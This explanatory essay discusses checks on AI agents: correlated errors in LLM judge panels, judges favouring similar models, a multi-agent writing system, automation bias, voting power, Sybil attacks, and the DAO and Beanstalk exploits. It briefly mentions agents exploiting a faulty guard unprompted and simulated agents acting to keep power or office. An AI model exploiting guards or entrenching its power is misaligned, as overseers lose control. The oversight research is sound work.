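Some of this agreement can be explained without a common flaw. One wrong answer is often more tempting than the others, and if the answer key is mistaken, good models will all give the correct answer and be marked wrong. But if several models all accept the same tempting but wrong explanation, a village that relies on them has the same problem as if they shared a flaw.

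Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar mistakes. So did more accurate models, even when their companies and architectures differed. A model from Google and one from a company called Writer chose the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two. An operator and a reviewer bought from different firms may therefore be less independent than they appear.

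Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the quarter of applicants that its model ranks highest. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3% would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Every firm was filling the same job, and some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable for it, so the 20% isn't an error rate. Still, the result shows why a second model's opinion may be of little use to someone whom the first model rejected.

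### How many opinions a panel is worth

A panel of judges is weakest when its members are wrong about the same cases. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this with nine models from seven companies. The models judged whether one sentence in each of 1,000 pairs follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. Each pair had labels from 100 people, and Kohli treated the majority label as the right answer.

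The study converts the overlap in mistakes into an effective number of independent judges,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar{\phi}}$$

where $k$ is the number of judges and $\bar{\phi}$ is the average correlation between the mistakes of two judges. A correlation of 0 would make nine judges worth nine, and a correlation of 1 would make them worth one. The measured correlation was 0.39, which makes them worth 2.18. If the correlation stayed the same, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth no more than about 2.6.

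The nine models were wrong on about 32% of the 1,000 items on average. If their errors were independent, all nine would be expected to be wrong together on fewer than one item, but they were all wrong on 51. The beta-factor model reproduces these 51 shared failures if $\beta$ is about 0.16. The correlation between two of the models implies a $\beta$ of about 0.5, because a few models shared many mistakes that the others did not make.

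When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time. A majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single model on 71.8%. On two similar sets of questions, the best single model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy that the panel lost through shared mistakes.

Other panels gave similar results. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) found that 32 models were equivalent to only about two independent votes on the same kind of task. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten openly available models were equivalent to 3.5 independent votes when they judged which of two answers was better. The average correlation between different models there was 0.24, which is lower than the 0.36 to 0.39 for two models that differed only in the random seed of their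 training, but still far from independence.

These figures depend on the task. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, and models might share fewer mistakes when they check clearer cases. People's mistakes overlap too. Kohli's table gives human annotators an effective number of 5.79 on the main set of questions, though the comparison favours them because human votes also determined the right answers.

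A designer can choose panel members for how they differ from one another. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* describes replacing some of the most accurate models on a panel with models ranked between 15th and 32nd. The new panel was more accurate and more independent because the strong models had largely duplicated one another's judgments.

### Judges that favour models like themselves

A model that judges other models can favour similar ones simply because they make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues used some models to grade others. When judge and candidate agreed on a wrong answer, the judge marked it as correct. Judges therefore overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company. They also underrated more accurate models, since a judge gives no credit for a right answer to a question it would have got wrong.

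Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether similarity itself raises a candidate's grade. They first needed a measure that doesn't confuse similarity with accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time agree on at least 81% of questions even if their mistakes are unrelated. Goel and colleagues therefore calculated

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

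where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the agreement between the two models, based on the probabilities they give to each answer, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy. A score of 0 means that the models are no more alike than chance would make them.

Goel and colleagues had nine language models judge written answers from 39 models as right or wrong, without an answer key. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, rated its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as 71% correct and Llama-3.1-70B as 67% correct. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, the smaller Qwen scored 41% and Llama 51%. All nine judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, similarity and marks were still correlated, with coefficients between 0.35 and 0.65.

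Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when different developers had made them. If this trend continues, models will become less useful as checks on one another just as people find it harder to spot the mistakes. Both studies rely heavily on exam-style questions, and developers have since replaced most of the models tested. Goel and colleagues showed only a correlation, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to a judge without changing its abilities.

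In the village, a reviewer could meet all four conditions of a check and still uphold most of the operator's mistakes, because it would have made the same ones. The residents can test for this by planting cut-offs they know are wrongful. If each of three programs misses 20 of 200 planted cut-offs, and all three miss the same six, then $\beta$ is about 6/20, or 0.3. Kim and colleagues similarly recommend measuring the errors of each pair of judge and candidate against known answers.

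### Giving overseers different information

A designer can also try to make checkers differ by controlling what each can see. *Artificial Organisations* (Waites, 2026) describes a document-writing system that does this. Waites argues that human organisations become reliable through separate duties and independent review, without assuming every employee is reliable, and that groups of software agents could do the same.

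Three of the system's seven agents do most of the work:

- The Composer writes a draft from a set of source documents.
- The Corroborator compares the draft with the sources and rejects it if they don't support every claim.
- The Critic receives only the draft and the assignment, and gives the draft a score out of 100.

A rejected draft goes back to the Composer with comments. So does a draft that scores below a threshold, usually 85.

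The Critic can't see the sources because a reader who knows the evidence exists may not notice when a draft fails to present it. A company would normally have to trust its staff not to look, but the software gives the Critic no function for opening the sources. This is regimentation of what an overseer can see.

Waites reports that the system completed 327 of 474 projects from early 2026. The Corroborator examined 733 documents and labelled 381 (52%) "fabricated". In the 98 projects with a full set of scores, the Critic's score rose by an average of 25 points between the first and last drafts, an average relative gain of 79%. Projects took 4.3 rounds on average, and a completed project cost $0.29.

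In one project, a user asked for a literature review but supplied only titles, authors and snippets from a search that had partly failed. The Composer first invented themes for the review, and the Corroborator rejected them. A later draft that merely listed the papers scored 28. The Composer then refused to invent a synthesis and offered four alternatives, and the Critic scored this response 85. Nobody had told the Composer to refuse, but it had access to documents about institutional design, which may have influenced it. Waites mentions an earlier case in which an agent moved towards refusal without such documents.

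The figures are weaker evidence than they look. Waites takes the nearly even split between accepted and rejected documents as a sign that the Corroborator distinguishes good drafts from bad ones, but tossing a coin would give the same split. Someone would need to check a sample of its verdicts by hand to find out whether it does. Also, "fabricated" means only that the sources don't support a claim. The Corroborator rejected six drafts about the system itself, even though some of the features they described existed.

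The 79% gain has a similar problem, because the Critic is part of the system under test. The system sends a draft back until the Critic's score reaches the threshold, so final scores would tend to be higher than first scores even if the Critic assigned them at random.

There is also no matched comparison, in which other arrangements attempt the same tasks with the same model and budget. One comparison would have a single agent do all the work and revise its own drafts for as many rounds, to test whether revision alone explains the improvement. Another would give the Critic access to the sources but instruct it not to open them, to test whether locking access adds anything to a written rule. Readers who don't know which arrangement produced each document would then have to grade them all. Waites proposes both comparisons and accepts that his observations are not yet definitive evidence.

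The agents also all ran on models from one family, Claude 4.5. If the Composer misreads a table in a source, the Corroborator may misread it in the same way, and the Critic can't notice because it never sees the table. Only the Corroborator can catch that kind of mistake, and it shares the Composer's weaknesses. Giving agents different information helps much less with mistakes that come from how the model reads than with mistakes that come from what an agent has seen.

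People also supervised the projects throughout. They supplied the sources, gave feedback and decided when to stop, so they may deserve some of the credit. Waites explains on the first page that the system wrote the paper about itself under his direction. He took responsibility for the result and published the data, which lets others check it.

### Human overseers

A person overseeing a model should be less likely to make the same mistakes as that model than another model would be. But the person loses some of this advantage by looking at the model's recommendation before making up their own mind.

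Psychologists call excessive reliance on such recommendations automation bias. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had people do a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. People with the aid missed events when it failed to alert them. They also followed its advice when it was wrong, even though their training and other, fully accurate instruments contradicted it. People without the aid did better at monitoring.

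Adding a second person may not reduce these errors. In a later experiment, Skitka and colleagues (2000) found that two-person crews made them as often as people working alone. If both people rely on the same aid, its failure is a common cause, as in the beta-factor model. In another study that year, participants made fewer of these errors when the experimenters held them accountable for their accuracy or overall performance.

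People don't always defer, however. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey (2015) found that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasting mistakes often preferred a human forecaster, even after seeing the algorithm do better. So overseers may defer most to programs whose mistakes are rare or hard to notice, which is where careful oversight is most needed.

*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) argues that human oversight can even reinforce the behaviour it should correct. Its scenario is a welfare system in which agents assess claims for the authorities. The scenario draws on SyRI, a Dutch system that combined government records to identify possible fraud. SyRI did not officially use ethnicity, but it used data such as place of residence, and the authorities applied it only in poor neighbourhoods.

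In the scenario, one agency's agent labels a claimant "high risk". Other agencies' agents receive the label without the data behind it and treat it as fact. Their own assessments tend to agree because they use similar data and methods. Each agency then takes the others' agreement as confirmation, although no one has re-examined the claimant's circumstances.

The few remaining human supervisors hear appeals and deal with unusual cases. They have heavy workloads and are told to save money, so they learn to trust the agents. Darius and colleagues expect the supervisors to value speed and consistency over careful judgement, and expect the agents to pick up these priorities from repeated contact with the supervisors.

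Suppose a supervisor has 200 cases in an eight-hour day, or 2.4 minutes for each. Accepting a recommendation takes one click, while rejecting it requires a written explanation. The supervisor accepts 99% of recommendations. If developers then use these decisions to train the next version of the agents, nearly all the old recommendations will be labeled as correct, including mistaken ones. Managers may also cite the 99% acceptance rate as proof that the agents are accurate and give the supervisor even more cases.

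The agencies' own data can make the problem worse. Suppose 5% of claimants in each of two neighbourhoods commit fraud. Investigators check 400 claimants in the first, because the agents consider it risky, and 100 in the second. They will find about 20 cases in the first and five in the second. Anyone who counts the cases but ignores the number of checks will conclude that the first neighbourhood has four times as much fraud.

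This scenario is hypothetical. Darius and colleagues knew of no welfare system that already used interacting agents in this way, and they don't claim that the outcome is inevitable. The least certain step is whether agents would absorb their supervisors' priorities. That happens only if the agents learn from the supervisors' decisions or developers adjust the agents to match them. If the agents never change, deferential supervisors will leave mistakes uncorrected but won't teach the agents to make more.

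An agency could protect its supervisors' independence by having them decide a random sample of cases before they see the agents' recommendations. In line with the finding about accountability, it could also plant errors and judge supervisors by how many they catch. Both measures take up staff time that the agents were meant to save.

In SyRI's case, the correction came from outside the agencies. Civil-rights groups sued the Dutch state, and in February 2020 judges in The Hague ruled that the law behind the system violated the right to private life. People SyRI had flagged would have found it hard to challenge their assessments, because the authorities did not disclose them.

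## Votes, branches and the right to change the rules

The judges in The Hague could end SyRI because Dutch law gave them that power and the welfare agencies had no way to take it back. When agents govern themselves, their designer has to create and protect such powers by deciding who votes, who does what, and who may change the rules. A mistake in any of these can leave one party in control of the others.

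### What a vote is worth

Suppose three agents decide how the village uses its battery. A has 50 votes, B has 49 and C has 1, and a proposal needs 51 to pass. B and C have only 50 votes between them, so nothing passes without A. A needs just one partner, and either will do, so B has no more influence than C and much less than A, even though B has only one vote fewer than A.

In 1965 the American lawyer John Banzhaf proposed a way to measure this. A member is critical to a winning coalition if the coalition would lose without it. The member's Banzhaf index is its share of all the critical positions,

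$$B_i = \frac{c_i}{\sum_j c_j}$$

where $c_i$ is the number of winning coalitions to which member $i$ is critical.

| Winning coalition | Votes | Critical members |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 99 | A and B |
| A and C | 51 | A and C |
| A, B and C | 100 | A |

A is critical three times, and B and C once each, so their indices are 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5. If the threshold rises from 51 to 52, A and C can no longer win together, and the indices become 1/2, 1/2 and 0. Whoever sets the threshold can therefore remove all of C's power without changing its voting weight.

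Banzhaf was writing about real councils, such as the board of Nassau County in New York. The board gave its six members 9, 9, 7, 3, 1 and 1 votes and required 16 to pass a measure. Any two of the three largest members could reach 16, but none of them could reach it with only the three smallest, so the three smallest could never change a result.

The index treats every coalition as equally likely, so it ignores alliances. If one firm supplies the agents for both B and C and they always vote together, they form a block of 50 that can stop any proposal A supports. Their joint share rises from 2/5 to 1/2. A designer therefore has to know how many votes each voter has and who controls it.

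### When voters can be copied

Giving every agent one vote does not guarantee equal power, because an agent is a program that its owner can copy. If the village gives a vote to every registered agent, one household can register 95 copies of its agent and hold 96 of the 191 votes, a majority.

In a 2002 paper, the Microsoft researcher John Douceur named this a Sybil attack, after a book about a woman diagnosed with multiple personalities. He showed that a system with no central authority to vouch for identities can't prevent the attack under realistic assumptions. If the system makes every supposed member solve a computing puzzle at the same moment, an attacker with ten times the computing power of the weakest honest member can still answer for ten members. If the system tests members at different times, the attacker can use the same computer for each test and invent any number of members.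 Letting existing members vouch for new ones fails once enough of the existing members are fake.

The village could avoid the problem by giving one vote to each electricity meter. This works because somebody already keeps a list of houses, but whoever keeps that list would then decide who votes. Charging a refundable deposit of £100 per agent would need no list, but a household could gain 95 extra votes by tying up £9,500, so votes would be weighted by wealth.

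Attaching votes to meters also determines who the members are. *Self-governing systems* (2025), an article on groups that combine people and software, argues that human values take priority as long as AI systems are not persons. On that view, the household holds the vote and its agent only casts it. But if 60 of the 96 households use the same company's agent, an update from that company could decide an election.

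### Orders from above and advice from above

Suppose a regional program coordinates 50 villages and sends this one a request to cut its evening demand by 20 kW. The regional program has data on the total supply but not on individual houses. The village's program can calculate that a 20 kW cut would switch off a clinic, but it has no data on how short of power the region is.

This lack of knowledge at every level is the subject of a position paper by Diaconescu, Porter and colleagues, *Hierarchical Self-awareness and Authority for Scalable Self-integrating Systems*. Higher levels can manage a wider area only by discarding detail. The paper compares three ways to settle conflicts between levels:

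- With top-down authority, the regional order prevails. This coordinates the villages well but may impose a cut that one of them can't sustain.
- With bottom-up authority, the region only gives advice, and each village decides. The clinic keeps its power, but every village may leave the cut to the others.
- With an iterative or "yoyo" scheme, proposals travel down and objections travel up. The village might offer 12 kW, and the region would look for the other 8 kW elsewhere.

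Diaconescu and colleagues think that bottom-up authority suits agents with little self-interest or little capacity to innovate, such as ants following scent trails. People find new ways to exploit shared signals, as speculators do with prices. Language-model agents are probably more like people in this respect, since some agents in the POLIS experiments exploited a faulty guard without being told to.

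The yoyo scheme looks best for the clinic, but the village needs an answer before evening, so someone has to decide what happens if the two levels still disagree at five o'clock. Whoever decides that has the final authority. The paper illustrates the schemes with existing systems but does not test which works best.

Ostrom's seventh principle, which the 2012 simulation left out, is that outside authorities should not interfere with a community's right to organise itself. *Knowledge management for democratic governance* points out that self-government can also fail from within, when a small group takes control and runs the system for its own benefit.

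### The iron law of oligarchy

The sociologist Robert Michels argued in 1911 that this happens to every organisation. He studied European socialist parties, above all Germany's Social Democrats, because they were committed to equality and should have been the least likely to be controlled by a few. He found that a large party needs full-time officials, who then gain skills, contacts and control of information that ordinary members lack. Members come to depend on these officials, who themselves come to depend on their jobs. Michels called this the "iron law of oligarchy".

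Oligarchy is better treated as a tendency than as a law. In *Union Democracy* (1956), Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman studied an American printers' union in which two parties had competed for decades and regularly replaced each other in office. They attributed this partly to the union's history and the printers' unusually close social life, so the case shows that organizations can avoid oligarchy, though not necessarily easily.

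An agent can drift in the same direction without ambition. If one program has allocated the village's electricity for three years, it has the best records of who needs what. A new program would make worse allocations at first, so the residents might well keep the old one even after it began to favour some of them.

The usual remedy is a fixed term of office, but Diaconescu and Pitt (2017), in *Technological Impacts in Socio-Technical Communities*, describe a drawback. Officials who will soon leave don't have to answer for the later effects of their decisions, and they have little reason to take an unpopular step whose benefits will come after they have gone. Diaconescu and Pitt ask how to prevent any ruler from causing too much damage, rather than who should rule. They quote five questions that the British politician Tony Benn put to powerful people, the last of which was "How do we get rid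 of you?" They recommend institutions that limit how rulers acquire, use and give up power, and they want members to be able to change those institutions.

Researchers have begun to look for this drift in language models. *Democracy-in-Silico* (2025) simulates societies in which language-model agents govern themselves under different institutions, and measures how far the agents act to preserve their own power. It argues that making one AI follow one person's intentions is not enough, because the behaviour of a society of agents also depends on its institutions.

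### Basic democracy in simulation

The political scientist Josiah Ober imagined a state called Demopolis, whose residents want to be safe and prosperous without living under a tyrant. He used it to define basic democracy as collective and limited self-government by citizens. Basic democracy doesn't include liberal commitments such as individual rights or social justice, although citizens may add them later. The founders of Demopolis agree on rules about participation, legislation and entrenchment, which makes some rules especially hard to change.

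Pitt and Ober (2018) turned this thought experiment into simulations in *Democracy by Design*. Course slides by Pitt and Mertzani (2024), *Constitutional Choice*, describe the set-up and results. The agents belong to a social network and repeatedly play a form of the public goods game. They also occasionally make collective decisions, such as who holds which office.

The participation rule is meant to prevent oligarchy. Ober's version requires all citizens to share in making, judging and enforcing the rules. In the simulation, this means equal sharing, measured with the Gini index, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one member has everything. Agents form opinions about how well the group is sharing its offices and then vote. The system was "quasi-stable" in these runs.

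Agents could defeat the rule by refusing to take office, which left a few others running everything by default, or by refusing to leave office and deliberately forming an oligarchy. Pitt and Mertzani added a procedure for minor claims to resolve such violations. Denser networks gave agents more opportunities to misbehave but also made it more likely that others would notice.

Another experiment let the best-connected agent appoint itself director and fill the other offices with its contacts. The participation rule could not prevent or correct this. Agents outside the favoured group could detect the takeover only if they were connected well enough to compare what they had seen. Pitt and Mertzani acknowledge that the Gini index also has limits. For example, it could be 0 in a group where everyone has spent ten days in office, even if one agent was always director and another always took the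 minutes.

The legislation rule is meant to prevent autocracy, in which a single representative takes over. Pitt and Mertzani model the choice as a game. Each cell below lists the representative's payoff first and the members' payoff second.

| | Members remove the representative | Members keep the representative |
|---|---|---|
| Representative abuses its power | 0, 1 | 5, 0 |
| Representative obeys the rules | −3, −3 | 1, 2 |

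If the members can see everything, they do better by removing an abusive representative and keeping an obedient one. The representative then earns 0 by abusing its power and 1 by obeying, so it obeys. If the members detect abuse only with probability $d$ and keep a representative they don't suspect, abuse then earns $5(1-d)$ on average, which is less than 1 only if $d$ is above 0.8. The power of removal therefore protects the members only if they detect more than four abuses in five. A representative that also controls what the members see could easily push $d$ below that.

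### Rules about changing rules

A representative could also abolish the rule that allows its removal. Pitt and Mertzani take their answer from Nomic, a game by the philosopher Peter Suber in which players make moves by changing the rules. An ordinary vote can change a mutable rule, but players must make an immutable rule mutable before they can change it. In the simulation, immutable rules govern how agents pass and repeal the mutable ones, which restrains a would-be autocrat.

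The slides also give an example of a limit that fails. In the "Republic of Absurdistan", an act lets a minister make regulations but forbids new taxes, retrospective rules and certain new crimes. Its last clause lets the same regulations modify the act, so the minister could delete the limits first and thereby absorb the check on the minister's own power.

Making every rule permanent would solve this problem but stop members from correcting bad rules. *Self-governing systems* argues that members sometimes have to break a rule to show that it needs changing. If 30 households exceed a limit, for example, the limit may be wrong. But the paper also warns that unrestricted power to change the rules tends to produce contradictions. It therefore recommends letting members change rules within fixed guardrails and giving them a right to appeal disciplinary decisions.

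Entrenchment is meant to prevent a majority from tyrannising a minority. To show the danger, Pitt and Mertzani simulated "MalDemopolis", where agents belong to type A or type B and the rule on citizenship can be changed. The agents first play a game over goods that benefit only part of the group, then one in which they can eliminate opponents. With equal numbers of each type and a quorum of 0.6, type A won 51% of the time. With 51 agents of type A and 49 of type B, it won 90% of the time. Raising the quorum to 0.66 did not protect the minority, and type A won 95% of the time.

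Pitt and Mertzani sensibly conclude that decisions about who belongs to the group should be separate from decisions about who gets what. Their experiment demonstrates the danger of combining the two more than it demonstrates the remedy. No simulation is needed to show that a majority can't vote the minority out if no vote can change citizenship. The harder problem is preventing whoever maintains the software from changing that rule.

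In a talk about this work, Pitt claimed that systems founded on basic democracy can reduce the risks of oligarchy, autocracy and majority tyranny. The simulations support this for the abuses that the researchers programmed, but the agents could not invent new ones. *Towards Computational Comparative Politics*, by Pitt, Kurka and Ober, argues that designers should make democratic governance a requirement from the start, because it is hard to add later. Two financial systems that handled real money are examples of what happens when designers have to add it later.

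### The DAO

The DAO was an investment fund that ran on Ethereum, a blockchain, which is a ledger that many computers maintain jointly. Programs that run on a blockchain are called smart contracts. In the spring of 2016, investors paid in about 12 million ether, Ethereum's currency, then worth about $150 million, and received tokens that let them vote on how to invest it. The fund had no board of directors, and its terms gave the code priority over any description of it in English.

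The DAO had some checks. A group of "curators" had to approve the recipients of investments, and members who disagreed with the majority could split off and take their share of the money. On 17 June 2016, an attacker exploited this protection for minorities to take other members' money. The code sent departing members their ether before it reduced their balance, so the attacker's program could withdraw the same share repeatedly before the first request had finished. It moved about 3.6 million ether into a new fund.

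The curators could not stop this, because members who split off did not need their approval. The code permitted each withdrawal, and nobody inside The DAO had the authority, as a court would, to rule that taking the same share repeatedly was not what the members had agreed to.

People outside the fund supplied the missing check. The DAO's code held the money in the new fund for about four weeks, which gave Ethereum's developers time to write a change to the ledger. On 20 July, most of the network adopted the change, which moved the ether to a contract where investors could reclaim it. A minority refused and continued to run the old ledger, now called Ethereum Classic, where the attacker kept the ether.

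These outsiders met the four conditions of a check. They could reverse the theft, the ledger was public, many of them would have lost money if confidence in Ethereum had collapsed, and The DAO could not dismiss them. But no rule specified when they should step in, or required those who had invested in The DAO to stand aside. Some prominent developers had also served as its curators. When a fault in another program, the Parity wallet, froze about 500,000 ether in November 2017, proposals to rescue it failed. So investors could not count on the check that had saved The DAO.

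### Beanstalk

Beanstalk, another program on Ethereum, issued a currency that was supposed to stay worth one dollar. Depositors received votes on changes to the program. An emergency procedure let a two-thirds majority carry out a proposal one day after its submission.

In April 2022, an attacker submitted a proposal to Beanstalk that would transfer its deposits to the attacker, and waited a day. The attacker then borrowed about $1 billion through flash loans, which a borrower takes out and repays within a single transaction. If the borrower can't repay, the whole transaction is cancelled, so the lender needs no security. The attacker deposited the borrowed money, received more than two thirds of the votes, passed the proposal, took the deposits and repaid the loans, all in one transaction. Beanstalk lost about $182 million, of which the attacker kept more than $75 million.

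To reach two thirds of the vote, a newcomer needs twice as many votes as all existing members combined. This is a strong protection only if votes are expensive to acquire. During that transaction, the attacker had a Banzhaf index of 1 and every other member had an index of 0.

Members had a day to read the proposal before the vote but no time to react between the vote and the loss. No second body had to approve the proposal. Counting only votes that members already held when the proposal appeared would have stopped this attack. A delay after the vote would have helped against more kinds of attack, provided somebody was watching and had the power to cancel the proposal.

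Nobody reversed the theft this time. The attacker already had the money and moved it through a service that conceals where funds have gone. The team behind Beanstalk suspended the program and removed the on-chain voting procedure. When Beanstalk reopened in August 2022, a group of human key-holders had to sign any change before it took effect, which applied the two-key rule from computer security and shared its usual weaknesses.

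### Three branches for agents

Some recent designs include separate bodies from the start. *AgentCity*, which uses deposits to make owners pay for their agents' misbehaviour, also divides power among agents, software and people. Its designers, Anbang Ruan and Xing Zhang, want to end what they call the "Logic Monopoly", in which the same group of agents plans, carries out and evaluates work.

The agents form the legislature, which decides how to divide a job into tasks, each with a budget, a deadline and a quality standard. A proposal needs five sponsors, and at least 60% of the agents must take part in the vote. Each agent ranks all the proposals, and the winner is generally the one that beats the most rivals in head-to-head comparisons. The winning proposal becomes a smart contract after a program checks it against four criteria, including its budget.

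The executive is software that assigns tasks to agents according to their prices, abilities and reputations. An agent must submit a fixed record of its work before anyone evaluates it, so the agent can't invent a better record afterwards. If an agent's behaviour departs too far from its usual pattern, the software freezes the task.

The judiciary is made up of humans. An "Override Panel" of at least five people, and preferably seven, can freeze or release agents, punish their owners and amend the constitution. The agents cannot change the constitution or the procedures for making law. This avoids the Absurdistan problem but, as *AgentCity* acknowledges, leaves the agents governing only their daily work.

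The panel does fairly well on the four conditions of a check, though each has a weak point:

| Condition | What the panel has | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Means | Power to freeze agents and punish owners | The panel can also amend the constitution it applies |
| Sight | A public record of contracts, votes and payments | The record does not show whether a service works correctly inside |
| Motive | Members can lose a deposit | The design assumes that enough members act competently and in good faith |
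| Tenure | Agents cannot dismiss members | The panel polices itself, because two thirds of its members can penalise another |

The power to amend the constitution is the most serious problem. *AgentCity* describes the judiciary as unable to initiate legislation, yet the panel can change the highest law and then judge cases under it. Montesquieu objected to combining legislative and judicial power in this way.

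Bribing the panel would be irrational, as *AgentCity* concludes, only if an attacker could steal less than 5/7, or about 71%, of a job's value. Each of the seven members would deposit a seventh of that value, and the attacker would have to compensate five of them for losing their deposits. An attacker who could steal the full value would still keep about 29% of it.

Voting faces the Sybil problem again. Every agent has one vote and must pay a deposit to register, but a wealthy owner can still buy votes by registering more agents. To catch groups that vote together, the system looks for agents that rank proposals in unusually similar ways. *AgentCity* calculates that this test would almost certainly detect five agents that submit identical rankings of five proposals. The test might also flag many innocent agents. There are 120 ways to rank five proposals, and 100 agents form 4,950 pairs. Even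 if all 100 ranked the proposals at random, about 41 pairs would match exactly, compared with ten pairs in the colluding group. Honest agents built on the same model would match more often still. With 20 proposals, there would be almost no chance matches, but colluders might escape detection by varying their rankings slightly.

None of this has been fully tested. The April 2026 version of *AgentCity* describes planned experiments in detail but reports results only from pilot studies with five agents. The main experiment would run 200 agents for 200 rounds in four versions of the economy, from one with no governance to one with all three branches. Halfway through, the researchers would add 15 hostile agents, remove 20 trusted ones and declare some completed work defective. They have published their hypotheses in advance, along with the results that would refute them, which makes a failure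 harder to explain away.

The plan would still leave the human branch largely untested. A program with fixed rules replaces the human judges, so it can't get tired, defer to a recommendation or take a bribe. Ruan and Zhang accept that this makes the judges look more consistent than real ones would be. The last version of the economy also introduces the judges and the financial incentives together, so any improvement could come from either. Ruan and Zhang also assume that four clerk agents, which register members, present evidence, run debates and write the contracts, are trustworthy. A dishonest registrar could admit fake voters, and a dishonest presenter of evidence could mislead the legislature.

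A companion working paper, Ruan (2026), *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, extends the same idea to a whole economy of companies run by agents. Its legislature sets the goals and limits of a job, its executive works inside protected hardware, and its judiciary checks the result before anyone releases it or takes an irreversible step. Disputes go to a "Judicial DAO". Checking before release is an advantage over The DAO, where help arrived after the theft. But if the members of this court voted in proportion to the tokens they held, someone could try to buy or borrow a majority, as happened at Beanstalk. Ruan illustrates the design with a hypothetical cross-border payment settlement, and concedes that it needs more work on why participants should accept the court's decisions.

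Both designs come from the NetX Foundation, which is developing a blockchain with its own token, $NETX. Ruan's paper presents that blockchain as the basis for governing agents, so its author has an interest in concluding that agents need one. The conclusion could still be right, but the planned experiment would not show whether it is. The experiment compares smart contracts with written instructions, and any kind of regimentation might work better than written instructions. A fairer test would include a version that enforces the same rules with ordinary software, run by three organisations that can't edit one another's records.

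## What happened when countries copied one another's constitutions

*AgentCity* takes its three branches from human constitutions. Countries have copied such branches from one another for more than two centuries, so there is a long record of what happens to a check in a new country. An institutional transplant is a law or institution that one society copies from another.

Montesquieu, who inspired many of the copies, doubted that such copying would work. He thought a nation's laws should suit its own people so closely that it would be "un grand hazard", a great coincidence, if they suited anyone else. He listed climate, soil, religion, trade, customs and the form of government among the things that tied laws to a place.

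### Kidneys and carburettors

Two legal scholars gave opposite answers to Montesquieu in the same year. Watson (1974), in *Legal Transplants*, rejected the idea that a society and its law are closely connected. Alan Watson was a historian of Roman law, which spread across Europe centuries after the society that produced it had disappeared. He concluded that most legal change comes from borrowing and that borrowing is easy.

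Otto Kahn-Freund, a labour lawyer who had left Germany in 1933, thought that how easily a law could be transferred to another country depended on the law. In *On Uses and Misuses of Comparative Law* (1974), he placed legal rules somewhere between a carburettor and a kidney. A mechanic who moves a carburettor from one car to another only has to fit it properly, but a body may reject a transplanted kidney. A rule about shipowners' liability is close to the carburettor, because ships and cargoes are much the same everywhere.

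Kahn-Freund accepted that climate, religion and custom had become weaker obstacles to borrowing laws as industrial countries grew more alike. England had recently borrowed even divorce law from Australia and New Zealand. But he argued that political obstacles had grown, so reformers should ask how far a foreign rule depends on who holds power in its home country, including unions, churches and employers. One of his main examples was labour law. Britain's Industrial Relations Act of 1971 borrowed from American law, most large unions refused to register under it, and a new government repealed it in 1974.

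By this test, constitutional checks are close to the kidney, because their whole purpose is to distribute power.

Watson replied in 1976 that reformers could successfully borrow a law even if they knew nothing about the society it came from. He and Kahn-Freund were partly arguing about what counts as success. Watson considered a transfer successful once lawyers in the new country used the rule, while Kahn-Freund wanted to know whether it would do the same job there.

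### The transplant effect

Berkowitz, Pistor and Richard tried to measure how well borrowed law works in *Economic Development, Legality, and the Transplant Effect* (2001; published as a journal article in 2003). They classified 49 countries by how each had first acquired a comprehensive system of formal law, usually in the nineteenth century. Ten, including England, France and the United States, had developed it largely at home, and the other 39 had imported it.

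They classed an import as "receptive" if the country had adapted the foreign law to local conditions or if its people already knew the law's basic principles. Japan's lawyers adapted what they imported, comparing French and German codes for years and leaving room for local custom. In Australia, English settlers already knew the law because they had brought it with them. Colombia met neither condition, having copied a Spanish commercial code almost blindly. The few changes it made suggest that nobody had considered their effect on business. They classed 11 imports as receptive and 28 as unreceptive.

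To measure how well the law worked, Berkowitz and colleagues combined ratings from 1980 to 1995 of the courts, the rule of law, corruption, and the risk that a government would seize property or break contracts. The resulting "legality" scores ran from 8.5 to 21.9. Their main estimate was

$$L = 16.73 - 3.02\,U - 2.06\,F + 4.27\,M$$

where $L$ is the legality score. $U$ is 1 for an unreceptive transplant, $F$ is 1 for a country with French-style law, and $M$ is 1 for a member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Each is otherwise 0. Outside the OECD, a receptive country with English-style law would score about 16.7 and an unreceptive one about 13.7. Receptive countries did about as well as those that had developed their own law.

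Allowing for the standard error, unreceptive borrowing lowered countries' scores by roughly 1.1 to 4.9 points. Berkowitz and colleagues found that it also lowered national income, but only by making the law less effective. They calculated that a receptive transplant would have raised Colombia's 1994 income per person from $1,400 to about $3,785.

The two groups hardly differed in their written law. Among the 49 countries, the unreceptive ones gave creditors slightly stronger rights on paper, though the difference was small enough to be chance. A reader could not have told from the statutes alone which countries had working courts.

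This supports Watson on how common borrowing is and Kahn-Freund on how much the receiving country matters. But the researchers who decided which transplants were receptive already knew how each country had turned out. Reclassifying six doubtful countries made little difference, which is reassuring. The overlap with OECD membership is a harder problem. Only four of the 28 unreceptive countries were members, compared with 18 of the other 21, so the data can barely separate the effect of receptive borrowing from whatever else the members had in common. Many of the unreceptive countries were also colonies, and colonial rule damaged them in other ways.

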